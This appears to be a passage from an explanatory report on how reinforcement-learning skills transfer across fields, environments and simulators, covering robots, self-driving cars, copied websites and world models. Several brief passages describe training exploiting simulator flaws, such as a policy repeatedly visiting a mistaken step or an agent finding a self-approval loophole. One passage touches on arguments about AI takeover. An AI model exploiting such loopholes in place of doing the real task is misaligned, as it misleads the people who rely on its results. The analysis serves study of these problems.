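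*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports results for 12 pairings of a training field with a different test field. In nine of them, the trained model did better than the base model. Training on mathematics brought the largest gain, 25.9 points on general reasoning. Mathematics was also the hardest field to improve by training on other fields, the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues found, and training on database queries lowered mathematics scores by 4.0 points. Skills often carry over between fields, but nobody can yet reliably predict which fields will benefit.

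Some parts of a skill may carry over to new work better than others. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) separates choosing a strategy from carrying it out. Its models were trained on synthetic tasks, then tested on mathematics without further training. Their tendency to examine a problem's structure before starting carried over, but careful execution still depended on training in mathematics. Similarly, a model could learn to break a legal question into parts without getting better at interpreting a statute.

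Cheng and colleagues got their best general models by training on all six fields together. These models beat the strongest comparable open models by 7.9% and 6.7% across 17 tasks. But the training covered every field in the test, so the result is better evidence that broad training helps than that skills transfer to new fields.

### From one environment to another

Agents that use tools face a further problem, because each environment has its own commands and its own way of reporting what happened. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models in one environment at a time and tested them in five. These are the results for a model with 7 billion parameters, in percentage points:

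| Training environment | Change in the same environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping website | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| Questions answered by searching | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| Crafting game | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| Household chores, in text | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| Grid world | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained about 41 points in the environments where it had trained and 3.4 points in others. Within a single environment, though, skills carried over well. A model that practised only the easy shopping tasks improved from 17.4% to 77.5% on the hard ones, almost as much as a model that practised the hard ones.

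Interface details explain some of the failures. The grid world gives the agent a list of available actions at every step. The model came to depend on that list, and its score fell from 28.6% to 10.3% on the shopping website, which it had never practised. Training on search questions instead raised the shopping score to 47.1%, because the model had learned to search for the key details rather than paste in the whole request.

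Developers can try to prevent such dependence by varying the interface during training. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most projects vary the tasks and environments but keep the same harness, the software that passes commands and results between the model and its environment. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that training carried over better from environments that gave the agent a lot of information about their state and required complex planning.

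The models that Xi and colleagues trained also kept most of what they had learned. When a model trained on shopping was then trained on the crafting game, its shopping score fell only from 86.5% to 86.3%. A developer can therefore make up for weak transfer by training a model on one environment after another. That may be enough for work that people can specify.

### More environments, same tests

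If training in varied environments produces general skill, scores on a fixed set of outside tests should rise with the number of environments. *Agent-World* tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter model in up to about 2,000 environments. The model's average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with most of the improvement coming from the first 500 environments.

Two details make the result less impressive. The score at zero environments is from the original Qwen model, but the trained models first imitated 40,000 attempts by a stronger model, so RL did not produce the full 20-point gain. Also, the score on one test, web search, rose from 7% to 47%, which accounts for half of the average gain. On MCP-Mark, a harder benchmark with five kinds of software, the finished model averaged only 8.9%, up from 2.4%. It scored 4.4% on GitHub tasks and 3.6% on tasks in the note-taking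 program Notion.

*Agent World Model* reports that training on 10 environments made a model much worse on outside benchmarks, probably because it adapted too closely to those 10. Training on 100 helped, and training on 526 helped more. Other teams saw less benefit when they tested the finished 8-billion-parameter model on a newer version of one of these benchmarks. It scored 0.25 points above its base model in *EnvACE* (2026) and 0.4 points below it in *Agent-World*, though *Agent-World* also reports an 8.2-point gain on customer-service tasks. All three teams had competing systems to promote.

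Adding environments usually adds training data too. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) separates the two effects by comparing training on 20,000 problems from one programming environment with training on 20,000 problems spread over four. Using four environments led to better results in mathematics, which was not part of this training. This is good evidence that variety itself helps. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) also argues that adding tasks to one environment is no substitute for adding environments.

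These experiments give the comparison with GPT-2 some support, but they used small models and mostly tested them on other software tasks with definite answers. They don't show that an agent that learns to use an unfamiliar database could also run a company.

### What counts as transfer

Convincing evidence of transfer needs a test that resembles nothing in the training. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) takes a sensible approach by excluding 30 of 200 environments from training at random and giving every model the same number of training examples. The starting model should also know how to format its answers and be allowed to think for as long as the trained model. Otherwise, better formatting or longer thinking can look like a new skill.

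Contamination, in which test questions or close copies of them get into the training data, can also produce false gains. Suppose a model correctly answers 40% of a benchmark's 500 questions. If 100 of those questions closely resemble training tasks and the model learns to answer 95% of them, its score rises to 51%, though it is no better at the other 400. Jiaxin Zhang warns in *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (2026) that teams which generate environments rarely measure this overlap. Most exclude a few known sources or rely on release dates.

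Sutskever's worry about environments modelled on tests is harder to rule out, because it can apply even if no test questions leaked into training. If a company builds hundreds of tasks in the style of a benchmark, a higher score is evidence that the model can do new tasks of that type. The score becomes misleading when people treat it as evidence about the whole profession that the benchmark represents. Outsiders can't tell whether a leading model's score reflects skill at that type of task or ability across the profession, because they don't know what the company trained it on.

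### Benchmark scores and useful work

Some benchmarks closely resemble real jobs. GDPval, from OpenAI, contains more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a tax return or making slides for a resort. Experts compare the model's work with a human professional's, and they don't test the model's general ability. Kourabi and Patel report that at the start of 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, matched or beat the human's work about 71% of the time.

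The estimates of economic benefit from the same period are much smaller. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei 访谈* (宝玉, 2026), a Chinese summary of the February interview, Amodei estimates that AI coding raises total productivity by 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months earlier. He didn't measure this, and models have improved since, but he had an incentive to choose a high number. He also agreed with Patel's objection that the share of code AI writes doesn't show how much productivity has improved. He said AI was already writing 90% of the code at Anthropic, and called that a very weak criterion.

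Much of the difference arises because writing code is only part of a software team's work. Suppose it takes 30% of the team's time, and the rest goes on things like deciding what to build and finding out what users want. If AI makes writing code twice as fast, the same work takes 85% of the time it used to, so the team's output rises by about 18%. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, output would rise by only 43%.

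Amodei attributes part of the delay to slow adoption. Large companies have to get legal approval, change security permissions and rewrite old software before they can use a new tool fully. Patel doubts that this explains much. A model can read a company's entire message history in minutes and is easier to take on than a new employee. Yet companies still spend enormous sums on hiring people, presumably because people can do something that models can't.

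Programming is a useful test case because AI developers have trained models on it so heavily that poor transfer from other fields can't explain a modest gain. Slow adoption and unreliable results, like the returning bug, explain some of why the gain isn't larger. But much of the remaining work is open-ended, and a programmer has to do it before there is a task to give the model. GDPval leaves this work out, because each of its tasks comes with a prompt and the necessary documents.

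## How faithful a simulation has to be

A skill that transfers between training environments can still fail in the real world if all those environments share an error. Premise 5, that practice in simulation transfers to the world, therefore depends on simulation fidelity, which is how closely a simulated environment matches the real one in the ways that matter for a given task.

The same simulator can be faithful for one task and useless for another. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator without the static would poorly predict what a camera in the room records. But if the static doesn't affect the task, the simulator is perfect for that task, because every way of behaving earns the same reward in the simulator as in the real room.

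Fidelity has three parts, and a copy of an airline's booking site could go wrong in any of them:

- The consequences of actions. Cancelling a ticket might refund the fare in the copy but produce only a voucher on the real site.
- The reward. The grader might accept any ticket to Rome, although the traveller has to arrive before noon.
- The mix of situations. The tasks might all involve one traveller with fixed dates, whereas real customers book for families and change their plans halfway through.

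A builder who copies the site's code exactly gets only the first part right.

Dann and colleagues also compare stricter and looser standards. The strictest is a digital twin, which produces the same sequences of events as reality, with the same probabilities, whatever the agent does. They consider this wasteful when a simulator can't capture everything. The loosest standard requires only that the best possible score be the same in both worlds, which is too weak because the simulator could give that score to the wrong course of action. They aim for a standard in between, where every policy that training might produce scores about the same in the simulator as in reality.

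### From proof checkers to people

Some training environments have the same rules as the real task. Lean checks proofs by the same rules during training as afterward, and a compiler does the same for programs. Sutton noted in a 2026 interview with Sequoia Capital that in games and mathematics the effect of every move or proof step is already known, so an agent doesn't have to learn it. These environments can still fall short on the other two parts of fidelity. The practice theorems may be unlike the ones mathematicians want to prove, and a program can pass its tests and still be bad.

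A copy of software is one step away from this. The original is a program too, so a builder can run the same commands on both and fix any differences. The remaining errors tend to be in features nobody thought to test, or in things outside the program, such as ten years of messy records or a payment that takes two days to clear.

Engineers who simulate physics usually know the equations, but they have to simplify them and fill in quantities that vary from one machine to the next. Sutton mentions the friction and wear in a robot's motors. The right value for friction changes as the robot ages, so even a careful measurement goes out of date.

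People and institutions are the hardest to imitate, because they have neither source code nor known equations. A builder can ask a language model to play a customer, or collect data on real customers. According to the podcast Latent Space, the company Simile has made simulated copies of 1,000 real people that reach 85% "behavioral accuracy", which is the company's own figure. The podcast also discusses using interviews, transactions and controlled trials, because text from the web captures what people say better than what they do. If a simulated person gave the right reply 85% of the time, independently at each turn, all ten replies in a ten-reply conversation would be right only about 20% of the time.

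### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, a standard result in RL theory, limits how far a policy's reward in a simulator can differ from its reward in reality. Kearns and Singh proved the first version in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the later form with its constants.

Suppose an agent can earn between 0 and 1 at every step, and a reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as one now. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon, is roughly the number of steps that matter. With γ = 0.99 it is 100, which is also the highest total the agent can earn. If V is a policy's expected total in reality and V̂ is its expected total in the simulator, then:

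|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

Here ε_R is the simulator's largest error about the reward in any situation, and ε_T is its largest error about what happens next. In each situation, this second error is the sum of the gaps between the real and simulated probabilities of every possible next situation. If the simulator sends the agent to the wrong place one time in 1,000, ε_T is 0.002, because the right place's probability is 0.001 too low and the wrong place's is 0.001 too high.

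Errors about rewards add up in proportion to the number of steps in a task, while errors about the consequences of actions can add up with the square of that number. This is because a wrong reward affects only one step, but a wrong consequence can also affect every later step, and a longer task has both more steps where an error can occur and more later steps for it to affect. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this as the reason some researchers let an agent take fewer than ten steps at a time inside a learned model.

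Lobel and Parr found that the lemma is too pessimistic over long horizons, because it lets more probability go astray than there is. They replaced it with the tightest possible limit:

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

The table compares the two for a simulator with perfect rewards that gets one step in 1,000 wrong. The errors are shares of the highest possible total reward.

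| Effective horizon | Largest error under the simulation lemma | Largest error under the tight limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 100 steps | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| 1,000 steps | 99.9% | 50.0% |

Even the tight limit describes the worst case. Lobel and Parr show that two very simple worlds reach it. In one, the agent earns the full reward forever, while in the other, each step brings a small chance of entering an inescapable state with no reward. Simulation errors therefore do the most damage when their effects are permanent.

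### A plan of 1,000 steps

Suppose each step in a simulator independently matches reality with probability 0.999, and no error can be repaired. A 1,000-step plan will then match reality throughout with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The probability is about 90% for 100 steps and less than 1% for 5,000. Reaching 90% over 1,000 steps would require a simulator that is wrong only about once in 9,500 steps.

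These figures improve a great deal if the agent can recover from mismatches. If it notices and fixes nine in ten, only one step in 10,000 goes wrong for good, and the chance that the 1,000-step plan stays on course is back to 90%. A simulator ten times as accurate would give the same gain. Many mismatches also make no difference to the result. A button in a different colour, for example, doesn't stop anyone from filing a report.

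### Why training finds a simulator's mistakes

The lemma applies to a single policy, but training searches for the policy with the highest reward in the simulator. Lobel and Parr show that this can double the error, because the simulator may overestimate the policy that scores highest in it and underestimate the one that is really best.

High average accuracy offers little protection, because ε_R and ε_T are the largest errors anywhere. Dann and colleagues point out that a simulator with 99% accuracy can fail at one crucial step, which a policy then learns to visit repeatedly. Suppose a simulator scores 990 of 1,000 possible plans correctly, and the best of these succeeds 80% of the time. The other ten always succeed in the simulator but never in reality. A plan picked at random will be one of those ten only 1% of the time, but an optimiser that picks the highest-scoring plan will choose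 one of them every time. More RL compute makes this worse if the mistakes are rare, since a longer search is more likely to find them.

Dann and colleagues turn this weakness into a way to improve simulators. They set up a game in which one player looks for the policy whose real and simulated rewards differ most, and the other corrects the simulator to shrink that difference:

minimise over simulators M̂ the maximum over policies π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|

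M is the real world. Finding the worst policy is provably an RL problem, in which the reward at each step is an estimate of the simulator's error there. An algorithm that would otherwise exploit the simulator's mistakes can therefore help find them. In simple control experiments, this reduced the error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. But the builder needs observations of the real world to know where the simulator is wrong.

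### Lee's argument that data come first

For the journalist Timothy Lee, that need for observations is the main objection to reaching superintelligence through simulation. *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, his article in Understanding AI, starts with chess. Stockfish has an Elo rating of 3545, while the best human player, Magnus Carlsen, is rated 2839 and should expect fewer than two points from 100 games against it. Lee thinks it's a mistake to conclude from this that an AI would dominate the world in the same way, because the world isn't a giant chess game.

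In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, Lee argues that an accurate simulation of the world takes a lot of real-world data to build, and so rejects the idea of having an AI practise in one as a chess program practises chess. A reader of Understanding AI quotes Lee as calling data gathering "an essential precondition for creating a realistic simulation". If so, the builders of a simulator would still have to do the slow work of observing the world, and an AI confined to a data centre could not use simulation to gain knowledge that nobody had collected.

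To be 95% confident that a simulator is wrong at most once in 1,000 steps, a tester has to compare roughly 3,000 steps with reality and find no mismatch. The tester would have to repeat this for each kind of step that behaves differently. If the simulator is a copy of a program, a computer can make these comparisons quickly. A chemical process could require 3,000 experiments, and for a banking crisis there are not 3,000 cases to study. Longer plans need a more accurate simulator. The number of observations required in Kearns and Singh's proof grows with the fourth power of the plan's length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 16. This is a worst-case guarantee, and most problems need far fewer observations.

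The available data are also uneven. According to *The eon of simulation*, an online essay, there is enough video to simulate the kinds of scenes people like to watch, but data are scarcer for older senses and for actions.

Lee is right that data have to come first, but how much they limit a simulator depends on the subject. Where a few rules govern everything, a small amount of data can be enough to simulate many new cases. The rules of Go fit on a page and allow more games than anyone could ever play. Measurements of gravity let engineers simulate the paths of spacecraft that nobody has launched. Where each case has its own causes, as in history or business, knowing about one case helps much less in predicting the next. A reader who disagreed with Lee accepted that a superintelligence would still need outside data, but expected it to build much better simulations from them than human scientists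 do. That leaves a narrower disagreement about how much anyone can work out from a given set of observations.

### The big world hypothesis

Sutton and Khurram Javed, his former student and Oak Lab co-founder, doubt that any amount of data would be enough. Under their big world hypothesis, the agent in many problems is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Such an agent can't perceive everything around it or store the best action for every situation, so it has to act on a rough approximation.

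*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis about agents that have to work without a perfect simulator, gives two reasons why Javed and Sutton think more powerful computers won't solve this problem. First, better sensors reveal more detail, which a simulator then has to reproduce. Today's smartphone cameras can generate more data in a week than OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Second, more compute also produces more complex agents, which are part of the world being simulated. A program can simulate a game of Go against a beginner by choosing moves more or less at random, but to simulate a game against AlphaZero, it has to reproduce AlphaZero's play.

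Sutton's favourite example is other people's minds. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, he told the hosts that their thoughts at that moment mattered to him, and that nobody could produce synthetic data about them. He concludes that learning can't stop when training ends. An agent with a small, imperfect picture of a huge world does best if it keeps adjusting that picture to the part of the world it is in.

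*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) expresses part of this mathematically. It treats an agent as a program running inside its environment. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell turns black or white according to its eight neighbours. A large enough pattern of cells can carry out any computation, but an agent made of cells is always smaller than the whole grid, however much it grows. A computer is likewise smaller than the physical world it is part of, so no simulator can copy everything.

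Lewandowski and colleagues also show that an agent in their setting does worse if it stops learning. This result is less general, because it depends on the agent's goal. They score agents on "interactivity", which is high when an agent keeps finding new, complex behaviour that it can still learn to predict. That goal already favours continual learning. An agent that files tax returns doesn't need ever more complex experience, and could do well for a year with fixed knowledge of that year's rules.

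Javed and Sutton don't object to simulation itself. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, one of the hosts pointed out that some self-driving car companies had successfully trained mostly in simulation. Javed answered that large teams of engineers must have repaired those simulators repeatedly, and asked whether only problems that can have such a team are worth solving. He said that agents should learn from simulators, "but simulators they make themselves". When an agent's own model makes a wrong prediction, the agent can correct it, while a simulator built by engineers stays wrong until one of them notices. Sutton agrees that an agent has to plan and imagine, and regards learning a model and then planning with it as the big ability the field still lacks.

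In 2002, Kearns and Singh described a simple agent of this type that models only the situations it has visited often. They proved that at any point, either some policy can do nearly as well as possible without leaving those situations, or some policy has a good chance of soon reaching an unfamiliar one. The agent can work out from its model which policy to follow, so it either earns a high reward or learns something new. The proof covers worlds with a limited number of distinct situations, and Javed and Sutton say the real world is not like that.

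### Good enough for the task

The usual reply to Lee, Javed and Sutton is that nobody needs to simulate the whole world, because a simulator can leave out almost everything and still include what one task depends on. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that controlled the heating and ventilation of three simulated buildings. It had no prior data, so it spent three hours collecting some, fitted a model of the building and used that model to plan. In one building, emissions were 31% lower than with a conventional controller, though in the other two they were slightly higher. After three hours, the model's predictions were hardly better than an untrained network's, and they became noticeably better only with 72 hours of data. The agent still kept the buildings comfortable, so fairly poor predictions can be enough for good decisions. According to the thesis, more complicated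 systems would need much more data.

Training in varied simulations can make up for some of what a developer doesn't know about the real environment. Suppose nobody has measured how slippery a factory floor is. A developer can train a robot on thousands of simulated floors, from very slippery to very rough. If the robot can walk on all of them and the real floor falls within that range, it can walk on the real one too. It may also learn to take a careful first step to find out how slippery the floor is. Dann and colleagues describe related methods that train a policy on several models at once, or on every model within a known range of error. They add that this range is usually unknown when the simulator was learned from data. A developer also has to think of a quantity before varying it, so training on floors that differ only in slipperiness won't prepare the robot for a floor with a step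 in it. And a policy that has to be safe on every possible floor may be slower than necessary on the real one.

Much valuable work already takes place on computers. A coding agent can train with the same compiler, libraries and operating system that it will use on the job, which leaves little to simulate. But digital work often involves other people. A simulation for training a support agent, for example, has to reproduce how customers answer its messages, which is harder than reproducing the messages themselves.

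The thesis contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, who observed that the internal representations of image and text models become more alike as the models grow. They infer that such networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If they are right, large learned simulators could eventually become accurate enough for skills to transfer without further training. However, agreement between models is weak evidence of accuracy, because models trained on similar data can share the same mistakes. A good representation of what the world looks like also doesn't guarantee good predictions of how an action will change it.

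### An expense program, a chemical reaction and a negotiation

The strength of each side's argument depends on the work. For example, an agent might practise filing expense reports in a copy of a company's software. A builder can collect data from the real program with almost no effort by running the same 3,000 commands on both versions overnight. Most mistakes are easy to repair, since the agent can reopen a report and correct it. The main risk is a loophole in the copy, such as a missing check that lets employees approve their own claims. The agent would find the loophole during training, but a builder can close it once someone notices. Lee's precondition is therefore easy to meet, and the big world matters mostly in unusual cases, such as when a receipt is unreadable or the company changes its rules.

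A chemist looking for a catalyst for a new reaction knows the underlying physical laws, but exact calculations are too slow for all but small molecules. Approximate calculations can be badly wrong about a reaction's speed, because the speed depends exponentially on the energy barrier the reaction has to cross. At room temperature, a 7% error in a barrier of 80 kilojoules per mole makes the predicted speed wrong by a factor of nearly ten. An optimiser that searches thousands of candidates will favour those whose barriers the simulator underestimates.

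Such a simulator can still save a lot of work. Suppose 10 of 10,000 candidates are good, and the simulator passes 8 of those 10 along with 5% of the bad ones. The chemist then tests about 508 candidates instead of 10,000 and finds 8 good catalysts. More than 98% of the candidates tested are bad, but the chemist's success rate is about 16 times higher than without the simulator. The chemist still needs laboratory tests to find out which candidates are good, as Lee's argument implies, and can use each result to improve the simulator.

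A negotiation is harder to simulate in all three respects. Suppose a company trains an agent to buy parts by having it bargain with a language model that plays the supplier. One of Lee's readers compared a model in this role to the game master of a role-playing game, whose players are limited by the game master's picture of the world, and worried that the model might take its scenarios from fiction. If the simulated supplier usually gives in after a third refusal, the agent will learn to refuse three times. A real supplier with other customers may walk away after the second refusal, and the agent can't undo that. The grader also has to score the deal at signing, although the deal's value depends on whether the supplier delivers good parts for years.

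The developer can partly address this by simulating suppliers who are patient, proud or desperate for cash, so that the agent can learn to find out which kind it faces. For routine purchases, a company with records of 50,000 past deals might build a fairly accurate imitation. A merger between two particular companies is harder to imitate, because it happens once and may depend on something that only one owner knows. People also change their behaviour in response to the agent. Once suppliers notice that it always refuses three times, they can raise their opening price, and a simulator based on last year's deals will no longer match their behaviour. The agent could practise general skills in simulation, such as asking what the other side needs, but it would have to learn about a particular owner during the negotiation.

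## What happens when systems trained in simulation meet the real world

The sim-to-real gap is the performance a system loses when it moves from a simulator to the real world. Robot builders have studied it the longest because practice on real machines is slow. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a survey of 232 works, notes that one project needed 13 robots and 17 months to record about 130,000 demonstrations.

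### Robots

Developers usually narrow the gap with domain randomisation, which means varying whatever they can't measure exactly from one simulation to the next, like the slipperiness of the floor in the earlier example. If the simulated worlds differ enough, the real one looks to the robot like one more variant. *ZEST* (2026), which trains robots in athletic movements, varies the ground's friction and the masses of the robot's parts, adds noise to its sensor readings and pushes it at random moments.

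In an early success in 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues used only synthetic images, with random textures, lighting and camera positions, to train a program to locate objects. It located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, accurately enough for a robot to grasp them.

Walking has transferred especially well. He and Xu describe a four-legged robot whose controller trained for about 20 minutes on thousands of simulated copies and then worked on real rough ground. By 2026 humanoids could also walk and handle objects after similar training. *SUGAR* (2026) trained a humanoid purely in simulation and tried it on six real tasks, ten times each. When something moved the object or interrupted the task, the robot could resume the task. But the researchers used a motion-capture system in these tests, which avoids much of the difficulty of seeing.

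The visual gap between simulation and the real world can be large. *VLK* (2026) tested how well a humanoid walked when the lighting and camera position changed. It succeeded 41% of the time when trained without randomised images and 90% when trained with them. Varying only the lighting during training raised success to 87%. These tests were run in a second simulator, so they measure resistance to changes the researchers had anticipated.

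Real robots also reveal conditions that nobody thought to vary in simulation. *HuMBLE* (2026) describes a humanoid that learned to walk with stiff ankles. This caused no trouble in simulation, but the real robot often stumbled when its foot landed at an unexpected angle. The team added rough ground to the simulator only after seeing this, so domain randomisation had not removed the need for real experience.

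Too much variation can also hurt performance. *ZEST* warns that it can make a robot overly cautious or overly aggressive. In *AffordSim* (2026), a robot had to put a banana on a plate, with the objects placed within a 10-centimetre range. The best model succeeded in 1 of 10 trials when training kept the objects' positions fixed, 5 when it varied them over 20 centimetres, and 4 when it varied them over 30. With only ten trials, a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%, so the results suggest that varying the positions helps but are only weak evidence that 30 centimetres is worse than 20.

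*Zero-HLM* (2026) provides the best evidence that simulated demonstrations can replace real ones. The team fine-tuned the same pretrained robot model, GR00T N1.7, on either 100 simulated demonstrations or 100 real ones. On real tasks that combined walking and handling objects, both versions failed more than half the time in the basic arrangement, with success rates of 43.3% for the simulated data and 46.7% for the real data. Simulated demonstrations were therefore about as useful as real ones, and the team could produce many more of them. After training on 800 simulated demonstrations that covered more starting positions, table locations and objects, the model succeeded 69% of the time in real arrangements that the 100 real demonstrations had not covered, compared with 23% for the model trained on those real demonstrations. But the models learned by imitation, so their success is only weak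 evidence of how well RL transfers.

Most successful projects also use some real data to correct the simulator or finish the training. He and Xu report that randomising the simulated physics was not enough for one four-legged robot in 2018, and its builders also had to model its motors more accurately. A later team replaced the motor equations with a neural network. In a 2019 experiment, a system trained in simulation picked up real objects 70% of the time. After 5,000 real grasps it reached 91%, about as good as a system that had learned from 580,000 real attempts, so simulation had replaced more than 99% of the real data.

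Touch is harder to simulate than vision because the forces between a fingertip and an object change very quickly and depend on tiny details of both surfaces. Simulators model these forces poorly, and He and Xu expect randomisation to help less with touch than with vision, although nobody has tested this in a controlled study.

He and Xu also graded the evidence in 185 papers. Of these, 145 made a comparison that isolated the thing being transferred, but only 15 of the 145 also reported how much the results varied. He and Xu found no independent replication of any of them. They chose the papers for relevance, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field. Still, most of the numbers above come from one laboratory testing its own robot.

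### Self-driving cars

A driving simulator has to reproduce both physics and the behavior of other road users. Companies use simulators to train driving software and to test it, and these uses require different kinds of evidence.

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu and colleagues (2022) at Waymo combined imitation of more than 100,000 miles of recorded human driving with RL in simulation. This cut failures in the most difficult scenarios by more than 38% compared with imitation alone. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained without human driving data. Their simulated cars drove 1.6 billion kilometres among copies of themselves, then beat earlier systems on scenarios recorded from real traffic. Both teams measured these gains in simulation, not on real roads.

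In other cases, developers use the simulator only to test a system, not to train it. In 2021, Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Arizona in simulation and replaced one of the drivers in each with its software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the drivers who had caused them, and 82% when it replaced the other drivers. These results depend on how accurately Waymo reconstructed each crash.

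Much of this work uses scenes from real driving, and records of real driving are needed to check how simulated drivers behave. By February 2026 Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, and billions more in simulation. The company then introduced a learned simulator that can generate what a car's cameras and laser sensors would detect in rare situations, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Simulation is most valuable for events like these, but there is little real driving to check it against. The success of self-driving cars is therefore evidence for combining simulation with a very large amount of real data.

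### Copied websites and apps

In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) argue that the gap is much smaller for websites than for robots if the simulated site faithfully reproduces the original's functions. Their coding agent copied websites at an average cost of $3.60 each. They fine-tuned two small models on attempts that had passed automatic checks in the copies, then tested them on live websites left out of training. The success rate rose from 13% to 20% for one model and from 11% to 25% for the other. However, the second model reached 24% when it was trained on existing collections of web tasks instead.

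*WebHarbor* (2026) makes the most direct comparison between training on copies and training on originals. The team built 153 copied websites with the help of coding agents and human reviewers. They took a model with 4 billion parameters that had already learned to browse by imitation, and trained it with RL on 123 of the copies. Another team had trained the same starting model on 704 live websites, with the same version of GRPO:

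| Test | Before RL | After RL on live websites | After RL on copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (live websites) | 60.2% | 74.1% | 81.2% |
| Online-Mind2Web (live websites) | 47.0% | 67.0% | 70.4% |
| WebArena (sites on the researchers' own computers) | 26.1% | 20.4% | 28.8% |

None of the websites in WebVoyager was among the copies used for training, so the agent had learned something more general than the layout of particular sites. One reason copies work better for training than real websites is that real websites block bots and change over time. When *WebHarbor* tested two live benchmarks, bot detection blocked about 38% of the tasks in one, and 22% of the tasks in the other were out of date. An agent practising on a copy can also log in, book a room and buy things, then reset the site and do it again.

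The size of the advantage is uncertain. The live-trained agent's scores on live websites come from the earlier team's paper, and the websites may have changed between the two tests. WebArena avoids this problem because its sites stay the same. On that test, training on copies raised the score by less than three points, while training on live websites lowered it. The team also trained only one small model.

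Four agents scored between 4.4 and 18.8 percentage points higher on *WebHarbor*'s copies of websites than on the live sites. GPT-5.1 had the largest gap, scoring 74.7% on the copies and 55.9% on the live sites. Some of the difference comes from blocked pages and outdated tasks, which are also part of the real web. The agents ranked in the same order on both, so a developer can use the copies to choose between agents but not to predict how often one will succeed on the live sites.

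In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested training an agent on copies of the websites it would later use. The Microsoft team built replicas of four sites, had GPT-5.4 complete tasks on them and fine-tuned a smaller model on GPT-5.4's successful attempts. The smaller model's success rate on the live sites rose from 73.4% to 83.4%, even though those sites had advertisements, delays and different layouts. The comparison model had trained on only a small amount of data from other sites, so part of the gain may come from simply having more training data. Of the final model's training data, 12.8% came from attempts in synthetic environments and 60% from attempts on the live web.

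Phone agents show a similar need for both simulated and real practice. In *PhoneWorld*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) copied 34 Android apps and gave two agents the same amount of RL. The first agent practised only on real apps, and the second spent half of its attempts on copies. On 150 tasks on real phones, the second agent succeeded 45.3% of the time and the first 40.7%, a difference of seven tasks. The second agent did better on tasks within a single app but slightly worse on those that involved several. The team also checked four of the copies, weighting each page by how often people visited it. The copies could display 97.7% of the pages but reproduced the functions of only 73.0%.

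In a separate experiment with imitation learning, the same team found that data from the copied apps was much more useful as an addition to other training data than as a replacement for it. They compared three training sets of equal size by testing the resulting models on AndroidWorld, an existing benchmark with different apps. The model trained only on the copied apps scored 46.6%, the one trained on data from AndroidWorld itself scored 56.9%, and the one trained on a mixture of the two scored 71.6%.

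Developers can deliberately add disruptions to simulated websites, much as robot builders randomise friction in simulation. *WebForge* (2026) adds pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays. These are easy to imitate once someone has listed them, but websites that personalise their pages or depend on outside services such as banks are harder to imitate.

For computer work, then, simulated practice clearly transfers, at least for small models and short tasks. *WebHarbor* allowed at most 30 steps per attempt on the live websites, so it didn't test whether small errors build up over the thousand-step plans discussed earlier. The best models also have little to learn from its tasks, since an AI judge passed GPT-6 Astra on more than 95% of the test tasks.

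### Video world models

A person or a coding agent has to write the rules of a copied website, whereas a world model learns its rules from recordings. The simplest kind is a neural network trained to predict the next frame of a video from earlier frames and the action that someone took. An agent can then practise inside the network by choosing an action, receiving a predicted frame, and choosing again. World models could simulate settings that nobody knows how to program.

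The best-known examples are Google DeepMind's Genie models. Genie 2 could sustain a world for up to 20 seconds, according to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind’s Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*. Genie 3, from 2025, can sustain one for several minutes and keeps up to a minute of what it has shown in memory, so a user can turn back and find the same place. It generates 24 frames per second, according to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, so five minutes takes 7,200 consecutive predictions. Each frame builds on the earlier ones, so mistakes can accumulate.

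Google DeepMind announced *Genie 4*, the newest version, in October 2026. It turns text and images into photorealistic worlds that a user can explore in real time. It adds sound and more realistic physics, and only selected testers have access (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*).

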